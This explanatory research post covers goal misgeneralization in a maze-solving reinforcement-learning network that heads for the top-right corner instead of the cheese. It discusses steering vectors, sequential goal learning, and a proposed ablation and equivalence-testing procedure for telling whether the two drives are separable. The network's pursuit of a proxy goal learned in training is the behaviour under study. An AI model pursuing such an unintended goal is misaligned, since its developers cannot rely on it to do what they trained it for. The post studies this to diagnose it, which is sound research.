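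Zeroing 16 such channels at once changed many moves in the one maze shown, though the network would still have gone to the cheese. The post's author calls this a poor test, because some of the important channels never come near zero. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero puts the network in a state it never normally enters.

If cheese-seeking and corner-seeking have separate parts, an experimenter is more likely to find them before this layer. The layer with the 11 cheese-tracking channels is a natural place to look.

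### Steering towards the corner

No one has found a comparable set of channels for the corner, but Turner found a way to strengthen corner-seeking. He altered a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this *top-right vector* often drew the network to the corner, even in some mazes where it normally stopped short. Subtracting the vector did almost nothing, so subtraction can't be used to ablate the corner drive.

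Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and described their effects as "roughly additive". Comparing the intact network with each change alone and both together resembles a test for an interaction, but the evidence is pictures of the network's moves, with no score from which to calculate one. Both changes also push the network towards the corner, and strengthening the corner drive gives no information about how removing it would affect cheese-seeking.

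Turner found that the cheese vector, at least, also worked in nearly all of the other versions of the network that Langosco and colleagues had trained, although one gave an ambiguous result. The exception was the 1×1 version, which never goes out of its way for cheese.

### Goals learned one after another

The corner drive may be left over from early in training. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers the guess that the network first learned to head for the top right and then learned to go to the cheese. On this account, the network stopped changing once it found the cheese every time, before the older goal had disappeared.

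Brown and Young deliberately trained agents on sequences of goals. The goals were 12 objects combining three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and another 96 learned one goal and then a second. To measure each agent's preferences, they gave every object a score, much like a chess rating. These scores correctly predicted the agent's choice in about 90% of the clear-cut pairs not used to fit them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never met in training.

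Brown and Young also explain why a feature shared by two goals holds back the learning of a new one. In their model, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises this value until it reaches a target. If every feature is equally easy to learn, the rule is

increase for each feature = (target − object's current value) / 2

Suppose the target is 2 and all features start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies 1 of the 2 points, so red and ring each gain only 0.5, leaving red at 1.5 and ring at 0.5. If the first goal had been a blue cross, which shares no feature with the red ring, red and ring would each have ended at 1.

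In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. In a larger set of 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut pairs. A version that ignored the order of training was correct in 87%, so the order had a small effect overall.

In the original maze network, the shared feature could be moves up and to the right, because they usually led towards both the corner and the cheese. If the network learned corner-seeking first, and this already took it most of the way to the cheese, training would have put less pressure on it to develop a cheese drive that works far from the corner. This would fit the finding that the cheese's distance from the corner is the best predictor of the network's choice.

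That is an extrapolation, though, because Brown and Young used one random seed per agent and studied only behaviour. Their model could fit equally well whether an agent stored its two goals in separate parts of its network or in the same parts.

### What remains untested

Mini and colleagues did not identify a corner-seeking circuit, selectively remove the corner drive, or ablate parts of both drives together. Their appendices add the comparison with random channels and one example that combines the two vectors, but don't fill these gaps. In the table of six ablation effects, the row for A (the set of cheese-tracking channels) has suggestive evidence, and the rows for B and the joint ablation are empty. It is therefore unknown whether this network's two drives are separable.

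### The full test

#### Scoring each drive

The first step is to measure each drive without interference from the other. Corner-seeking is easiest to measure in mazes without cheese. At each junction, the experimenter takes the log-probability of the move towards the corner and subtracts the average log-probability of the other open moves. (The network has 15 outputs for only five actions, so the probabilities of outputs that produce the same action must first be added together.)

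To measure cheese-seeking, the experimenter places cheese on one branch of a junction and then on another, changing nothing else. The score is half the shift in the difference between the two branches' log-probabilities. If cheese always shifts this difference by 3 toward its branch, the difference moves from 3 above its level without cheese to 3 below, and the score is 3. The corner's effect is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. The cheese must be close enough to affect the intact network, since otherwise there is no cheese-seeking for an ablation to reduce.

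Both scores should come from mazes where the correct move is up, down, left and right equally often. Otherwise, a channel like 121 would appear to belong to whichever drive required moving up more often.

A third score measures conflict between the drives at decision squares. It is the log-probability of the move towards the cheese minus that of the move towards the corner. One drive might suppress the other only when they favour different moves, and the other two scores might not detect this.

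#### Choosing the components

The experimenter chooses A and B on one group of mazes and tests them on another. A can start with the 11 known channels, plus any others whose ablation clearly lowers cheese-seeking. B requires a new search, in which the experimenter can ablate channels in the same layer and rank them by how much corner-seeking falls in mazes without cheese. The search should also include ablations of groups, such as clusters from the weight graph or the channels that change most in the top-right vector, because ablating channels one at a time can miss redundant ones.

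If the same channels rank highest for both drives, the search has not found separate sets. Otherwise, the experimenter finalizes the two sets, A and B, before looking at the test mazes.

#### Ablating A, B and both

Each test maze needs the usual four runs. For A, the replacement activations can come from the same maze with the cheese removed. B has no equally good replacement, because every maze has a top-right corner. One option is to use average activations across many mazes, then repeat the test with activations from randomly chosen mazes.

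The scores should stay in log-probabilities, because converting them to probabilities can create or hide an interaction.

#### Looking for backups and better directions

The next step is conditional co-ablation, which tests whether other channels matter more once A or B is ablated. This step is especially important here because there is evidence of unidentified cheese circuits. If the experimenter finds a backup for cheese-seeking that does not affect corner-seeking, they can add it to A and repeat the test on new mazes. A backup that serves both drives counts against their independence.

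Channels may also be the wrong units. The two drives usually favoured the same moves in training, so the range condition gives some reason to expect channels that mix them. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with a linear map fitted to find a separate subspace for each drive. A map over all 32,768 activations in the layer would have more than a billion parameters. Applying one map to the 128 channels at every position needs only 16,384, and suits a convolutional network, which also uses the same filters at every position.

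#### Random sets and new networks

The experimenter also needs both kinds of comparison set described earlier: random sets of the same size from the same layer, and sets whose ablation does as much overall harm as ablating A or B.

A result from one network might also be an accident of its random starting weights. The 15 existing versions don't settle this, because each was trained with the cheese in a different-sized block. The experimenter needs to train several networks that differ only in their random seeds, and to search for A and B again in each one, because channel 55 in one network has no particular connection to channel 55 in another.

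#### A network with a known answer

If the test fails to find separate drives, the method may be at fault. A *positive control* is a case where the effect is known to exist, so a working method should detect it. For the maze, an engineer could build a network that adds the outputs of two pathways with no connections between them. One pathway would learn to find cheese anywhere in the maze, and the other would learn to reach the top-right corner from images with the cheese erased. Before the test, the engineer would shuffle the channels and, for the subspace test, mix them with a rotation, so that their arrangement doesn't reveal the two pathways.

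The procedure should then recover the two pathways and show that they are separate. If it can't, failing to separate the drives in the original network is very weak evidence that they are inseparable. The control also shows how small an interaction the method can measure. Adding the probabilities of several outputs for one action is not linear, so even two separate pathways may show a slight interaction.

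The opposite error is finding two drives where there is only one. The experimenter can guard against it with the earlier check, which treats cheese-seeking in two random halves of the mazes as separate behaviours.

### Showing that an interaction is negligible

An ordinary significance test assumes that the interaction is zero and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. A non-significant result may mean that the interaction is tiny or that the data are too noisy to reveal it. An experimenter who treats such a result as proof of independence could therefore get that answer by running a small, careless experiment.

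*Equivalence testing* reverses the starting assumption. The experimenter first sets a margin, below which an interaction would be too small to matter. The starting assumption is then that the interaction is at least that large, in either direction, and the experimenter looks for evidence against it. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to show that the interaction is above the negative margin and the other that it is below the positive margin. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the interaction's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins.

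The two kinds of test can disagree, as these invented results show for a margin of 0.3 logits:

| Estimated interaction | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | No | −0.62 to 1.02 | Not shown |
| 0.12 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.04 to 0.20 | Yes |

The interaction in the top row could easily be zero, but it could also be as large as 1 logit. The interaction in the bottom row is almost certainly not zero, but it is too small to matter.

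The margin should depend on the purpose of the test. A change of 0.3 logits would turn an even choice between two moves into a 57% preference for one, which might be acceptable for a maze but far too much for a safety-critical system. The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin would make any interaction count as negligible.

The interval should also reflect differences between networks. If the interaction varies across ten networks with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, the 90% interval for the average extends about 0.12 on either side. With a standard deviation of 0.6, it extends about 0.35, so the test can't pass even if the average is exactly zero. Running more mazes makes each network's result more precise but doesn't reduce real differences between networks.

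### From a table to a verdict

The numbers below are invented averages over ten networks, in log-probability units, with 90% intervals and a margin of 0.3. "Growth" is the largest increase in the effect of any other group of channels after removing A (for cheese-seeking) or B (for corner-seeking), measured on new mazes. We assume the method has also passed its positive control.

| | Cheese-seeking | Corner-seeking | Conflict |
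|---|---|---|---|
| Intact score | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Loss without A | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 2.3 ± 0.2 |
| Loss without B | 0.05 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 0.2 | −1.9 ± 0.2 |
| Loss without both | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 2.05 ± 0.2 | 0.45 ± 0.2 |
| Interaction | 0.05 ± 0.15 | 0.05 ± 0.15 | 0.05 ± 0.15 |
| Growth | 0.15 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | not measured |
| Loss without a random set | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

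Ablating A greatly reduces cheese-seeking, and ablating B greatly reduces corner-seeking. Both losses are far larger than those from ablating random sets. In the conflict column, the loss from ablating B is negative because removing the corner drive increases cheese-seeking.

Seven quantities need to be negligible: A's effect on corner-seeking, B's effect on cheese-seeking, the three interactions and the two growth figures. All seven intervals lie within the margin, and the highest upper bound is 0.25, for growth on cheese-seeking. Testing seven quantities does not make a false verdict of independence more likely, because every one has to pass.

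A and B are functionally independent to within 0.3 logits. This result covers about three-quarters of each drive, since the networks keep 0.8 of their 3.2 points of cheese-seeking without A and 0.7 of their 2.6 points of corner-seeking without B. The remaining quarter could come from parts that the two drives share.

If ablating both sets lowered cheese-seeking by 3.0 instead of 2.5, the single ablations would still show the same double dissociation, but the interaction would be 3.0 − 2.4 − 0.05 = 0.55, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.70. The whole interval is above the margin, so the conclusion would be reversed. As in the earlier example of a hidden backup, B would contribute almost nothing to cheese-seeking in the intact network but 0.6 points once A is ablated.

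Suppose instead that the loss is still 2.5 but the networks differ more, so that the interaction on cheese-seeking is 0.05 ± 0.4, an interval from −0.35 to 0.45. An ordinary test would find no significant interaction because the interval includes zero, but the interval also extends beyond the margin on both sides. The experimenter could not call the drives either independent or dependent, and would need about four times as many networks to halve the interval's width.
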